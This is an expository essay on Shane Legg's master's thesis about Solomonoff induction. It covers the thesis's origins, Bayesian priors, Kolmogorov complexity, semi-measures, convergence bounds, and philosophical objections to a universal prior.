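# Shane Legg's master's thesis on Solomonoff induction

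## The thesis and the problem of prediction

"Solomonoff Induction" is the master's thesis of Shane Legg, a New Zealand computer scientist who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. Legg wrote it at the University of Auckland under Cristian Calude, a mathematician who works on randomness and the limits of computation. The thesis is about a theory that the American researcher Ray Solomonoff began to publish in 1960, which deals with how to predict the next part of a sequence from its start. Roughly, Solomonoff's method is to consider every explanation that a computer program could express, give more weight to the shorter programs, and average their predictions.

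Nobody can carry out the full procedure, because no program can compute the weights exactly. The theory has lasted anyway as an account of ideal prediction. In his doctoral dissertation, *Machine Super Intelligence*, completed about a decade after the thesis, Legg (2008) called it "a kind of grand unified theory of inductive inference".

### Where the thesis came from

The thesis has two titles and two dates. The University of Auckland's *Post-Graduate Students* page, which covers the students Calude supervised, lists it as "Solomonov Induction and Algorithmic Information Theory", dated 1996. The Centre for Discrete Mathematics and Theoretical Computer Science (CDMTCS), which Calude co-directed, issued it in March 1997 as report 030 under the shorter title, and most people cite it that way. According to an item in CDMTCS's *Archived News*, Legg completed his master's degree in mathematics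 in 1996, and the report followed the next March.

The thesis therefore dates from 1996 and the report from 1997. The evidence for 1996 is good but not perfect. Both pages are closely connected to Calude and may well share a source, and another item in the same news archive dates Legg's doctorate to 2004, four years too early. Still, nothing contradicts 1996, and Legg usually cites the work as "Legg, 1997", which fits the date of the report. The University of Auckland's list of the Centre's reports runs to May 2009 and has a single entry for Legg's. The Centre marked several other reports on that list as revised, so if Legg reworked the text in those years, the Centre did not reissue it.

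In the preface to his later dissertation, Legg explains that small parts of its second chapter derive from the thesis. That chapter is an introduction for readers who find the mathematical literature difficult, and it begins with the basics of inductive inference. In the LessWrong post *Solomonoff Induction, by Shane Legg*, cousin_it (2011) describes having tried to work out whether a person whose reasoning is computable could ever out-predict Solomonoff's method by more than a fixed margin. Legg's text did not answer that directly, but its technical details helped, above all the difference between measures, which are ordinary probability assignments, and semi-measures, which may lose some probability as a sequence grows longer. A commenter under the post found Legg's write-up handy but thought that another paper went into much more of the relevant detail. These accounts suggest that the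 thesis is a careful exposition of known theory, and neither Legg nor cousin_it credits it with a new theorem.

Auckland was a natural place to write a thesis on Solomonoff induction. The universities of Auckland and Waikato had founded the Centre only in 1995, as a joint venture to support basic research between mathematics and computing. CDMTCS's *1996 Annual Report* lists its four main fields as artificial intelligence, combinatorial optimisation, computability and complexity, and constructive algorithmics. Solomonoff's theory falls under two of these. It also belongs to Calude's specialty, algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Gregory Chaitin of IBM, one of the founders of that field, sat on the Centre's advisory board. Calude had supervised theses in the field in Bucharest before moving to New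 Zealand, and in 1996 he published a report on its open problems through the Centre.

The interest continued after Legg's time as a student. In September 1999 the Centre published a report by Calude, Helmut Jürgensen and Legg on solving problems with finite test sets. *Universal Semimeasures* (Hay, 2007), another Auckland master's thesis that Calude co-supervised, covers nearly the same subject as Legg's.

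Legg had already worked in a related area. The dissertation mentions in passing two of his publications from 1996, one written alone and the other with John Cleary, a Waikato computer scientist and member of the Centre. The first was about fitting linear regression models by how much information they need, and the second was about using description length to judge whether a rule found in data is significant. In both, a model is penalised for its complexity, and Solomonoff's theory takes that idea about as far as it can go.

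### Predicting the next bit

Solomonoff considered the problem of predicting binary sequences. An observer sees a string of zeros and ones, one bit at a time, and before each new bit states the probability that it will be a one. Restricting the problem to bits excludes almost nothing, since any record that a computer can store is already a string of bits. A year of weather could be written as a one for each wet day and a zero for each dry day, and a photograph could be written as a longer string.

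More importantly, the observer does not act. Legg calls the problem passive because whether a prediction is right or wrong has no effect on what comes next. Predicting the movement of the planets is passive in this sense, and so is predicting the stock market if the investor is too small to move prices. Playing chess is not passive, because a player's moves change what the player sees next.

The setting also changes the usual philosophical question. The problem of induction is normally about what justifies inferring a general law, such as "all ravens are black", from the observation that every raven so far has been black. Solomonoff's observer only has to give a probability for the color of the next raven, then for the one after that. The observer still relies heavily on general hypotheses to make these predictions, but can hold several at once without declaring any of them true.

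Even the simplest prediction runs into trouble quickly. One of the examples in Legg's dissertation is the sequence 1, 3, 5, 7. Nearly everyone continues it with 9, on the hypothesis that the nth term is 2n − 1. But consider this formula:

2n − 1 + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)

For n = 1, 2, 3 or 4, one of the brackets is zero, so the product is zero and the formula still gives 1, 3, 5 and 7. For n = 5, the product is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24, so the next term is 33.

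The data do not rule out 33. Multiplying the product by any constant c leaves the first four terms unchanged and makes the fifth 9 + 24c, so a suitable c can make the fifth term any number. Seeing more terms does not help, since a longer product will fit any finite list. If the only test of a hypothesis is whether it agrees with what has happened, the past gives no basis for predicting the future.

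Two old pieces of advice apply here. The first, which goes back to the Greek philosopher Epicurus, is to keep every hypothesis consistent with the observations, because the evidence gives no ground for rejecting any of them and one might be right. The second, Occam's razor, named after the medieval philosopher William of Ockham, is to prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Most people are following the razor when they say 9.

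Epicurus's principle keeps the formula that gives 33 and Occam's razor rules it out, but the two are compatible if "prefer" means "give more weight to" instead of "select". An observer can keep both formulas, put nearly all the weight on 2n − 1, and leave a little on the other in case the fifth term is 33. Bayes's rule turns these weights into a method, and Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi (2007) begin their encyclopedia article on Solomonoff's probability with a section on "Bayes, Occam and Epicurus".

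### Bayes' rule and a suspicious coin

Thomas Bayes was an eighteenth-century English clergyman, and the rule named after him says how the weights should change as evidence comes in. Write P(h) for the probability of a hypothesis h before any data, which is its prior, and P(D | h) for the probability that h gives to the data D. Then the probability of h after seeing the data, its posterior, is

P(h | D) = P(D | h) × P(h) / P(D)

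where P(D) is the sum of P(D | h) × P(h) over all the hypotheses. In words, each hypothesis keeps its old weight in proportion to how strongly it predicted what happened, and dividing by P(D) makes the new weights add up to one again.

The second example in Legg's thesis is a coin that may be two-headed, two-tailed, or fair. Each possibility starts with a prior of 1/3. Four tosses all come up heads.

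| Coin | Prior | Probability of four heads | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads | 1/3 | 1 | 16/17 |
| Two tails | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Fair | 1/3 | 1/16 | 1/17 |

The first head rules out the two-tailed coin. The fair coin is still consistent with the tosses, so Epicurus's principle keeps it, but it gave the four heads only a 1/16 chance and now has one-sixteenth the weight of the two-headed coin. To predict the fifth toss, the observer takes a weighted average over the two remaining coins. The two-headed coin contributes 16/17 × 1 and the fair coin 1/17 × 1/2, so the probability of another head is 33/34, or about 97 per cent.

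The same number can be calculated without a posterior. Before any tosses, the overall probability of four heads is 1/3 × (1 + 0 + 1/16) = 17/48, and the overall probability of five heads is 1/3 × (1 + 0 + 1/32) = 11/32. Dividing the second by the first again gives 33/34. So anyone who can assign a probability to every possible string of observations has a complete method of prediction, because the probability of the next symbol is the probability of the string with that symbol added, divided by the probability of the string so far. Solomonoff's theory provides such an assignment.

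### Which prior?

Bayes' rule is a theorem of probability theory, and hardly anyone disputes it. The problem is that it takes the priors as given. In the coin example, the three priors of one third had no particular justification.

The starting probabilities matter a great deal. Suppose the coin came out of an ordinary pocket, and a second observer gives 98 per cent to its being fair and 1 per cent to each of the trick coins. After the same four heads, this observer puts the probability of a fifth at about 57 per cent, compared with 97 per cent for the first. Both have reasoned correctly from different starting points. If the heads continue, their predictions converge. After twenty in a row, both put the probability of another head above 99.99 per cent, because the evidence outweighs the difference in their starting probabilities.

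That is reassuring only if the right hypothesis was on the list. Suppose the coin is bent and lands heads 70 per cent of the time. The first tail eliminates the two-headed coin, the first head eliminates the two-tailed one, and from then on the observer is certain that the coin is fair. A million tosses will not change this, because a hypothesis with a prior of zero always has a posterior of zero. This is why Epicurus's rule matters in practice, and it is a strong reason to begin with a very large class of hypotheses.

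A large class of hypotheses makes the priors harder to choose. Three hypotheses can have equal priors, but infinitely many cannot, because any equal share above zero would add up to more than one. Fewer than a thousand hypotheses can each have a prior above 1/1000, and a similar limit applies to any other positive threshold. Since only finitely many formulas have a given length, an infinite list must include arbitrarily long ones, and all the sufficiently long ones must have very small priors. Anyone who considers infinitely many hypotheses must therefore accept a mild version of Occam's razor. This version still allows the formula that leads to 33 to have a thousand times the prior of 2n − 1.

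An observer who tries to be neutral by treating every possible sequence of observations as equally likely cannot learn anything from them. For example, there are 32 possible sequences of five tosses. After four heads, two of them remain, one ending in heads and one in tails, and with equal weights the next toss is fifty-fifty. It would still be fifty-fifty after four million heads. An observer who instead gives equal weight to three coins learns very fast. Nobody can follow the instruction to "assume nothing" until the alternatives have been specified.

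Solomonoff proposed treating the alternatives as computer programs and using each program's length to set its weight. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) defend this as a formal framework for induction that combines algorithmic information theory with Bayesian reasoning. Legg defends it almost as strongly in the dissertation, which presents the incomputability of the prior as the only thing that keeps Solomonoff's model from solving the problem of induction.

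The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg (2026) disagrees, holding that there is no universal prior. Behind this view is a family of "no free lunch" results, according to which, loosely, no learning method beats every other in all possible circumstances. The observer who treats all sequences alike is a small illustration. That observer could have learned something only by favouring some sequences over others, and anyone who does so will predict badly if one of the others turns up. Sterkenburg cautions that a precise version of such a result has to specify the learning problem and what counts as success, and that if the standard of success is weak enough, there may be free lunches after all. A defender of Solomonoff can therefore grant that the prior makes an assumption and argue that it is an exceptionally weak one, namely that some program, of whatever length, captures the pattern in the data.

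## How a prior over all computable hypotheses is built

Solomonoff turned the assumption that some program captures the pattern into numbers by means of a thought experiment. Take a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can run any program, and write its program by tossing a fair coin, one toss per bit. Most programs written this way are junk, but some of them print something. The prior probability of a string x is the probability that the output begins with x:

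M(x) = the sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) over all programs p whose output begins with x

Here ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits, and 2^(−ℓ(p)) is the probability that fair coin tosses produce exactly that program. M is called the Solomonoff prior, and the computer used to define it is called the reference machine.

Simple strings get higher probability under this definition, even though it doesn't mention simplicity. Random bits have about a one in a million chance of producing a given 20-bit program, and about one in a billion for a 30-bit program. Legg's thesis compares two programs in C. One prints ones forever and takes a single short line. The other prints the digits of π and would have to be at least ten times as long, so random bits are far less likely to produce it.

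The sum is infinite unless it is defined carefully. Suppose adding extra bits to the end of a program didn't change its output. There are 2^n ways to add n bits, and each resulting program is 2^n times less likely than the original. Together, the programs for each n would add the original's full probability to the sum again, and n has no upper limit. According to Li and Vitányi's *Inductive Reasoning and Kolmogorov Complexity* (1992), Solomonoff's first proposal had this kind of fault. Solomonoff patched it with normalising terms, and in 1970 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Levin found a cleaner formulation.

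The modern solution is to use a machine that reads its input one bit at a time and never erases what it has printed. A program counts towards M(x) only if the machine needs the program's last bit to finish printing x. For example, if the machine finishes printing x when it reads the last bit of 011, the longer programs 0110 and 0111 do not count.

### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x and then halts. In this definition, no program may be the beginning of another, so the machine can tell where each one ends. A string of a million ones has low complexity, but a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length can be printed by a program more than ten bits shorter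 than the string.

Li and Vitányi prove that the probability of a random program printing exactly x and halting equals 2^(−K(x)), up to a constant factor. It follows that if many long programs together make a string probable, the string also has a short program.

K depends on the reference machine, much as the length of a program depends on the programming language. Solomonoff, the Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov and Chaitin all gave versions of the invariance theorem, which limits how much this matters. The proof is short. Number all the machines, and build a universal machine U that reads n zeros, then a one, then a program p, and runs p on machine n. Whatever machine n can print from p, U can print from p and n + 1 extra bits, so

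K_U(x) ≤ K_n(x) + n + 1

The extra program length does not depend on x. If machine n is also universal, it can run U's programs with a fixed number of extra bits, so the two complexities never differ by more than a constant. A constant of a few thousand bits is trivial for a string of a billion bits, but for a short string it can be longer than the rest of the program. Objections to the choice of machine start from this problem with short strings.

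No algorithm can compute K(x) for every x. Running all programs in parallel and recording the shortest one so far that has printed x and halted gives an upper limit on K(x), which can fall as more programs finish. But some shorter programs will still be running, and one of them might eventually print x and halt. To rule that out, one would have to know which programs eventually halt, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine this.

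No program can compute K for every string. If one could, a slightly longer program could go through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity exceeds some number N. A number like 2^1000 takes very few bits to specify, so for large enough N this program would be far shorter than N bits. That is a contradiction, because no program that short can print a string with complexity above N.

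### When the output stops

An ordinary probability assignment over bit sequences, called a measure, obeys two rules. The empty string, with which every sequence begins, has probability 1. And for every string x,

ν(x) = ν(x0) + ν(x1)

because a sequence that begins with x must go on with a 0 or a 1. M breaks the second rule. Some programs print 1111 and then run for ever in silence. They add to M(1111) but to neither M(11110) nor M(11111), so the two extensions sum to less than the string itself. A semi-measure is an assignment that may fall short in this way: the empty string gets at most 1, and ν(x) ≥ ν(x0) + ν(x1).

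Hay gives an example of a semi-measure that does not involve computers. Someone tosses two coins repeatedly, writing 0 if the first shows heads and 1 if both show tails, and stopping otherwise. The sequence starts with 0 with probability 1/2 and with 1 with probability 1/4. The missing 1/4 is the chance that the sequence is empty. Legg's dissertation describes a semi-measure as "a kind of defective probability measure". Hay disagrees and proves that semi-measures that assign 1 to the empty string are proper measures over a larger space, which contains finite sequences as well as infinite ones.

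The halting problem also rules out the tidier approach of discarding the silent programs. Hay describes a machine that reads i zeros and a one, runs the ith program on a list, and prints a plus sign if that program halts. With random input, the probability that a plus sign comes first is the sum of 2^(−(i+1)) over every i whose program halts. Anyone who could compute this probability to any precision could solve the halting problem by running all the programs until those that had halted accounted for nearly the whole sum. Any program still running whose term was larger than the remainder would never halt.

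The number is easy to approximate from below, though, by running all the programs in parallel and adding 2^(−(i+1)) whenever program i halts. The total never falls and approaches the true value, but we can't tell at any stage how far it still has to go. A function that a program can approximate in this way is called lower semi-computable, or "enumerable" in Legg's terminology. M is one of these functions, because we can run all programs in parallel and add 2^(−ℓ(p)) whenever a program p finishes printing x.

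Lower semi-computability adds new hypotheses only if the probabilities are allowed to sum to less than 1. Li and Vitányi point out that lower semi-computable probabilities that sum to exactly 1 are also computable. This is because the estimates approach the true values from below, so once they total 0.999, none can be more than 0.001 too low.

### One list of every hypothesis

Giving every lower semi-computable semi-measure a weight requires a list of them. There is no general way to tell, by inspecting a program, whether it approximates a semi-measure. Legg's dissertation states that a single Turing machine can still generate the list, and refers readers to his master's thesis or a textbook by Li and Vitányi for the details.

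Li and Vitányi's 1992 article gives a full proof for a simpler case, in which each hypothesis assigns probabilities to separate objects and the total must not exceed 1. The proof does not try to identify the bad programs. It repairs them:

1. List all programs, which is easy because each is a finite string of bits. Treat each one as a source of estimates that should return a fraction for any object x and any stage k.
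2. For each object, keep the highest estimate so far, so that the estimates never fall. If the program gets stuck, leave its estimates where they are.
3. At stage k, look only at the first k objects and add up their estimates. If the total is at most 1, accept the update.
4. If the total is above 1, reject the update and freeze the estimates for good.

The repair leaves a program unchanged if it already approximates a semi-measure from below, because its estimates cannot add up to more than the true values do. It turns every other program into one that approximates some semi-measure, possibly a trivial one. For example, a program that gets stuck immediately assigns zero to everything. The repaired list therefore contains exactly the lower semi-computable semi-measures.

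Sequences need one more correction. A string x must have at least as much probability as x0 and x1 together, but a good program can break this rule temporarily if its estimate for 11 rises before its estimate for 1. Freezing that program would lose a legitimate hypothesis. Instead, at each stage, the construction works back from the longest strings under consideration to the empty string. Wherever the estimates for a string's two extensions add up to more than the string's own estimate, it raises that estimate to their sum. If the program computes a genuine semi-measure, the raised estimate cannot exceed the string's true value, which is at least as large as the sum. The construction freezes the program's estimates only if the empty string's value would exceed 1, which shows that the program does not compute a semi-measure. Hay makes the same kind of correction by raising the probabilities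 of a long string's prefixes just enough to match when the string turns out to have a probability of at least 1/4.

Many programs compute the same function, so each semi-measure appears on the list many times. The repetition is harmless.

### Mixing the hypotheses

A hypothesis's position on the list is a poor measure of its complexity, because a large number can have a short description. The number 2^1000 takes a few symbols to describe, while a far smaller number made of 100 random bits takes about 100 bits. Legg therefore defines K(μ), the complexity of a hypothesis μ, as the length of the shortest program that prints its position. The prior weight of μ is 2^(−K(μ)), the chance of producing that program by tossing a fair coin for each bit.

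The choice of weights makes a large practical difference. Li and Vitányi's proof gives the nth hypothesis a weight of 2^(−n), which is enough for the theorem but leaves the millionth with a weight of 2^(−1,000,000). Weighting each hypothesis by the length of the shortest program that prints its index would give the millionth far more weight, because a program that prints "one million" needs only a few dozen bits plus a constant.

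The Solomonoff-Levin prior is the average of all the hypotheses under these weights:

ξ(x) = the sum of 2^(−K(ν)) × ν(x) over every ν on the list

The weights add up to at most 1 because none of the shortest programs is the beginning of another. A toy example with three hypotheses and illustrative weights shows how the sum behaves.

| Hypothesis | Weight | Contribution to 1111 | Contribution to 11111 |
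|---|---|---|---|
| All ones | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Fair coin | 1/4 | 1/64 | 1/128 |
| All zeros | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 7/8 | 33/64 | 65/128 |

After 1111, the probability that the next bit is a 1 is 65/128 divided by 33/64, which is 65/66, or about 98.5 per cent. The weights sum to only 7/8, but scaling them up to sum to 1 would multiply both totals by the same factor and leave the prediction unchanged.

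The remaining 1/8 goes to a program that prints 11 and then nothing more. The string 11 gets 1/2 + 1/16 + 1/8 = 11/16. Its extensions 111 and 110 get 17/32 and 1/32, which add up to 9/16. The missing 1/8 belongs to the program that stopped printing. After seeing 11, an observer therefore assigns probability 17/22 to another 1, 1/22 to a 0, and 4/22 to there being no next bit. The real ξ loses probability in the same way each time a program stops printing. Rescaling ξ turns it into a proper measure, but Legg notes that the result is no longer lower semi-computable.

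The main property of ξ follows directly from its definition. It is a sum of terms that are never negative, and one of the terms is 2^(−K(μ)) × μ(x). So for every hypothesis μ on the list and every string x,

ξ(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) μ(x)

This property is called dominance. If μ has a complexity of 100 bits, then ξ never gives a string less than 2^(−100) times the probability μ gives it, however long the string is. Hay measures error by the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to what happened, so ξ's total error is never more than 100 bits greater than μ's. One of Hay's examples compares a predictor whose error on a non-empty string is its length plus 10 bits with another whose error is twice the length. The first predictor's error exceeds the second's by at most 10 bits, whereas the second's exceeds the first's by an amount that grows without limit as the string gets longer.

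ξ also belongs to its own list. Estimates of K come down from above, so estimates of the weights go up from below, and the whole sum is lower semi-computable. No computable measure could play this role for the computable measures. Given any candidate, compute its predictions and build a sequence against it, always choosing a next bit to which the candidate gives, say, at most 60 per cent. The candidate's probability for the first n bits is then at most 0.6^n. But the sequence is computable, so some computable measure predicts it with certainty, and the candidate cannot stay above a fixed fraction of that measure. The trick fails against ξ because nobody can compute its predictions.

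### Why the two priors agree

M is defined using random programs and ξ using a weighted list of hypotheses, but each is at least a fixed fraction of the other. The thesis states this as a theorem without proof. In the comments under the February 2011 post *Solomonoff Induction, by Shane Legg*, cousin_it called the equivalence "the tricky part" and said they had worked it out with a little help from the texts. Another commenter thought it was clear once you wrote down what the two algorithms do.

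One direction is easy. M is a lower semi-computable semi-measure, so it is on the list, and ξ dominates everything on the list.

The other direction requires a program that, given random bits, prints a sequence beginning with x with probability ξ(x). Suppose the reference machine can run this program after reading a fixed c-bit prefix. Random input starts with that prefix with probability 2^(−c), so M(x) ≥ 2^(−c) ξ(x).

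A commenter under the post sketched the sampler for the simple case of separate objects. The sampler treats the random bits as the binary digits of a point between 0 and 1 and approximates the semi-measure from below. Whenever its estimate for an object rises, it assigns that object the next unused stretch of the line, with a length equal to the increase. When a stretch covers the point, the sampler prints the object it belongs to. The chance of printing any object is the total length of its stretches, which is its probability. If no stretch ever covers the point, the sampler prints nothing, which accounts for the missing probability.

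The commenter expected the sequence case to be harder but thought the same idea would work. It works if the stretches are nested, so that those for x0 and x1 lie inside those for x. The program prints the next bit once the point falls inside a smaller stretch. It can't take back a printed bit, so stretches must never shrink, and they never need to because the estimates only rise. The semi-measure inequality ensures that the stretches for x always have room for those for x0 and x1.

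Hay's thesis, which lists Legg's among earlier works with similar results, proves the sequence case in full by a new method. It builds the sampler from a growing list of requests, each of which specifies what the output must begin with when the input begins with certain bits. The difficulty is choosing which inputs to use. In one example, with outputs written here as letters, inputs that begin with 00 have printed A, inputs that begin with 01 have printed AB, and the rest have printed nothing. The estimate for AAB then rises to 1/4. Using the inputs that begin with 10 would give AAB a probability of 1/4, but it would also raise the probability of starting with A from 1/2 to 3/4. That might be too high, and the program could never lower it. Using the inputs that begin with 00 instead leaves it at 1/2. Hay's procedure always picks the available inputs whose output already matches the longest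 initial part of the target.

Every lower semi-computable semi-measure that gives the empty string probability 1 is exactly, not just up to a constant, the output distribution of some machine that reads random bits. Vitányi (2013) likewise notes, for separate objects, that the list of semi-measures can also be interpreted in terms of machines.

Once every hypothesis is a machine, a universal machine can provide dominance without a mixture. Hay's universal machine reads i zeros and a one, then behaves like machine i. Random input begins with that code with probability 2^(−(i+1)), so the universal machine gives every string at least 2^(−(i+1)) times the probability that machine i gives it. The constant in the bound is the number of extra bits needed to simulate machine i.

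Hay also strengthens the definition of dominance. The usual definition compares the probabilities that a sequence begins with x, so a prior can satisfy it while assigning zero probability to the sequence ending after x. Hay's "strong dominance" also compares the probabilities that the sequence ends after x, and the standard constructions of the universal prior satisfy it.

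## What the theory guarantees about prediction

Consider again the bent coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time. An observer who allows only for fair, two-headed and two-tailed coins ends up saying 50 per cent for ever, which is a squared error of 0.04 on every toss. Over an endless run of tosses those errors add up to infinity. In 1978 Solomonoff proved that this cannot happen to an observer who uses the universal prior. If the data come from any computable measure μ, then

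S_1 + S_2 + S_3 + … ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K(μ)

Here S_t is the expected squared error at step t. It is the squared difference between the probabilities that ξ and μ give to the next bit being 0, averaged over all the strings that μ might have produced by then. The right-hand side is a fixed number, so the total stays finite however long the sequence runs. The observer doesn't need to know μ, or even K(μ).

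Solomonoff's own version used a normalised prior, rescaled at each step so that the two next-bit probabilities add up to 1. In the earlier example of a program that prints 11 and stops, rescaling turns 17/22 and 1/22 into 17/18 and 1/18. In *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, Solomonoff credits Peter Gács with the proof for the unnormalised prior. Rescaling can only raise the probability of the bit that comes next, so the normalised prior has the smaller bound.

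### Why the total is finite

Legg's thesis states the theorem and shows the step that uses dominance, but omits the rest of the proof, which is short.

Start with a single bit. Suppose the true probability of a 0 is y and the predictor says z. The relative entropy between them is

d = y ln(y/z) + (1 − y) ln((1 − y)/(1 − z))

This is the average extra penalty for saying z instead of y, if the penalty for each bit is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to it. It is zero when z = y and positive otherwise. It is also never less than twice the squared error:

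2(y − z)² ≤ d

For the bent coin and the observer who says 50 per cent, the two sides of the inequality are 0.08 and about 0.082. The inequality always holds because, for any fixed y, the gap d − 2(y − z)² is zero at z = y and never shrinks as z moves away from y in either direction. The slope of the gap as z changes is (z − y) × (1/(z(1 − z)) − 4), and the second factor is never negative because z(1 − z) is at most 1/4. If the predictor's two probabilities add up to less than 1, as ξ's can, the missing probability only makes the penalty larger.

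A predictor's probability for a whole string is the product of its next-bit probabilities, and logarithms turn products into sums. So the expected relative entropies for the first n bits add up to at most the expected value of ln(μ(x)/ξ(x)), where x is the string of those n bits.

Finally, dominance means that ξ(x) is at least 2^(−K(μ)) μ(x) for strings of every length, so the ratio μ(x)/ξ(x) is at most 2^(K(μ)) and its logarithm is at most K(μ) ln 2. The squared errors sum to at most half of K(μ) ln 2, which is the theorem.

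Only the last step of the proof uses a property specific to ξ. The same theorem holds for any mixture that gives μ a weight of w, with ln(1/w)/2 on the right-hand side.

### A source of 100 bits

If K(μ) is 100 bits, the total expected squared error over all steps is at most about 34.7. The expected squared error on a single step can therefore exceed 0.01 (roughly a ten-percentage-point miss) at most 3,465 times.

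When the source is a deterministic program, the observer's errors are simpler to count. Suppose the observer always guesses the bit with the higher probability under ξ. If the guess is wrong, ξ gave the true bit a probability of at most 1/2, so each wrong guess at least halves ξ's probability for the true sequence. That probability starts no higher than 1 and never falls below 2^(−100), so the observer makes at most 100 wrong guesses.

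For a random source, the bound applies to the average total error over the sequences that μ might produce, so the total for a particular sequence can be higher. The probability that it reaches a hundred times the bound is at most 1 per cent. The probability that it is infinite is zero, so the errors shrink to zero with probability 1, which still allows exceptions. Hutter and Muchnik (2007), in *On semimeasures predicting Martin-Löf random sequences*, showed that some universal priors fail to converge on certain sequences that pass every computable test of randomness. They also built a non-universal predictor that converges on all such sequences.

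The theorem does not determine when the bad steps occur, and they need not come early. A program that prints ones until the 2^1000th bit and zeros afterwards is quite short, yet an observer would have no warning of the change. Solomonoff gives a more everyday example, in which someone asks the system questions about algebra until its errors are small and then switches to linguistics. The errors then rise sharply, which the theorem allows for because a source that can answer both kinds of question has a longer description.

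The average error over the first n bits shrinks at least in proportion to 1/n, but Solomonoff slightly overstates the result when he concludes that the errors on individual bits must shrink faster than 1/n. The sequence of all ones is a counterexample. ξ always assigns some probability to a program that prints n ones and then a zero, and when n = 2^k that program is short. Its weight falls no faster than about 1/k², while 1/n falls like 2^(−k). For large k, ξ's squared error at those steps is therefore far above 1/n.

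### If the world is not computable

The convergence theorem requires the true distribution μ to be computable, and nobody knows whether the world is computable. Sterkenburg's (2026) chapter *Solomonoff Induction*, which shares its title with Legg's thesis, repeats a quip by the statistician Schervish that nature may not share statisticians' computability restrictions.

The best reply comes from a different guarantee, which uses Hay's measure of error, the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Its usual name is log loss. Measured in bits, saying 50 per cent always costs one, and being certain and right costs nothing. For any computable predictor ρ and any string x,

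loss of ξ − loss of ρ = log₂(ρ(x)/ξ(x)) ≤ K(ρ)

The inequality again comes from dominance, applied to ρ instead of μ. It involves no average and assumes no true source. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) even let an adversary choose the data.

Suppose ρ has a complexity of 100 bits and always assigns heads a probability of 70 per cent. On any sequence of a million tosses with 700,000 heads, regardless of how it was produced, ρ loses about 881,300 bits and ξ loses at most 100 more. An observer who always assigns 50 per cent loses exactly a million bits.

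So the world doesn't have to be computable, as long as the rival is. This answers the question cousin_it brought to Legg's text, and *Solomonoff Induction, by Shane Legg* adds that the answer holds even in an uncomputable universe that "loves the human". Sterkenburg compares this kind of argument to one by the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who accepted that nobody can show in advance that induction will work but hoped to show that it works if anything does.

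I think of this as a good answer to a narrower question than the one the objector asked.

ξ can keep pace with every computable rival and still predict badly, because the data may defeat all of them.

The size of the constant matters too. A predictor that says 50 per cent every time loses n bits on n bits of data, so a guarantee that ξ will stay within a billion bits of a complex rival is trivial until there are more than a billion bits to predict. A similar total loss also doesn't guarantee similar predictions. Sterkenburg notes that ξ may not converge on a sequence even if some predictor in its pool does. If the rival's losses shrink so slowly that they add up to infinity, ξ can match its total and still make occasional bad predictions forever. Unlike its rivals, ξ is not computable, so nobody can use it.

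### A badly chosen machine

Both guarantees contain K, which depends on the reference machine. The invariance theorem limits the difference in K between any two reference machines to a constant, but that constant can be large enough for the choice of machine to determine every prediction anyone will ever make.

Given an ordinary reference machine U, we can build another, V, that first reads 20 bits. If they are all zeros, V runs the rest of its input on U. Otherwise it prints 11110 and then copies out the rest of its input. V is universal because any program for U runs on V with 20 zeros in front. But random input starts with 20 zeros less than once in a million times, so if 1 stands for heads and 0 for tails, V's prior gives tails a probability of more than 99.9999 per cent after four heads.

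If the fifth toss is a head, the programs that print 11110 are ruled out, and V's predictions match U's exactly from then on. The only harm is one very bad prediction, with a log loss of a little over 20 bits.

A designer could make V much worse by having it read a million bits instead of 20 and, unless they are all zeros, print random bits that are each 99 per cent likely to be tails. An observer using this machine would have to see about 150,000 heads in a row before expecting another. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a general result by Jan Leike and Hutter that a universal prior can have any distribution over the sequences of a given finite length. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, concludes that a poor enough machine makes the error bounds arbitrarily large.

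*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that if the complexities two machines assign to each hypothesis differ by at most c bits, the normalised prior weights they give a hypothesis can differ by a factor of up to 4^c. Even for c = 20, that factor is about a trillion.

Leike's dissertation, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), points out that Solomonoff induction succeeds asymptotically even for terrible choices of machine. One could therefore accept only the results that hold on every machine, such as the result that the probability of another 1 tends to 1 as the run of ones grows. *Realism about the external world* (2026) adopts this policy. The policy is consistent, but under it the theory makes no prediction for the fifth toss after four heads.

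### Sterkenburg's case against a universal prior

Sterkenburg argues that the invariance theorem sounds stronger than it is because of the order in which one chooses the machines and the sequence. If one fixes two machines first and then lets the sequence grow, the two complexities per bit converge. But someone with a particular body of data already has a fixed sequence, and depending on which machines they then choose, the difference can be anything. The construction of V confirms this, and the criticism seems to me unanswerable on this point.

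 Nobody can read a single correct prior off the mathematics.

A separate criticism concerns Occam's razor. Supporters often say that the theory explains why simple hypotheses deserve more weight. In a 2016 article on Solomonoff prediction and Occam's razor, Sterkenburg recast that argument in Bayesian terms and concluded that it does not justify giving simple hypotheses more weight. On this reading, the apparent preference for simplicity is the assumption that the source is computable.

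The 2026 chapter adds two reasons for doubt. First, the same family of priors arises if the random input comes from a biased coin, or almost any other computable source, instead of a fair one. A program's probability then no longer depends only on its length, and the simple link between probability and compression disappears. Second, the proof of convergence relies on dominance, and Sterkenburg asks what simplicity adds to it. Young supports this with a prior that has the dominance property but does not correspond to any universal machine of the usual kind.

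The proof above confirms Sterkenburg's point, since it requires only that μ have positive weight. Simplicity does affect the size of the bound, however. Weights based on K are at least a fixed fraction of any other weights that a program can approximate from below, so no such scheme can improve on them by more than a constant number of bits, which again depends on the machine. This efficiency is a good reason to use weights based on K, but it doesn't imply that the world is simple.

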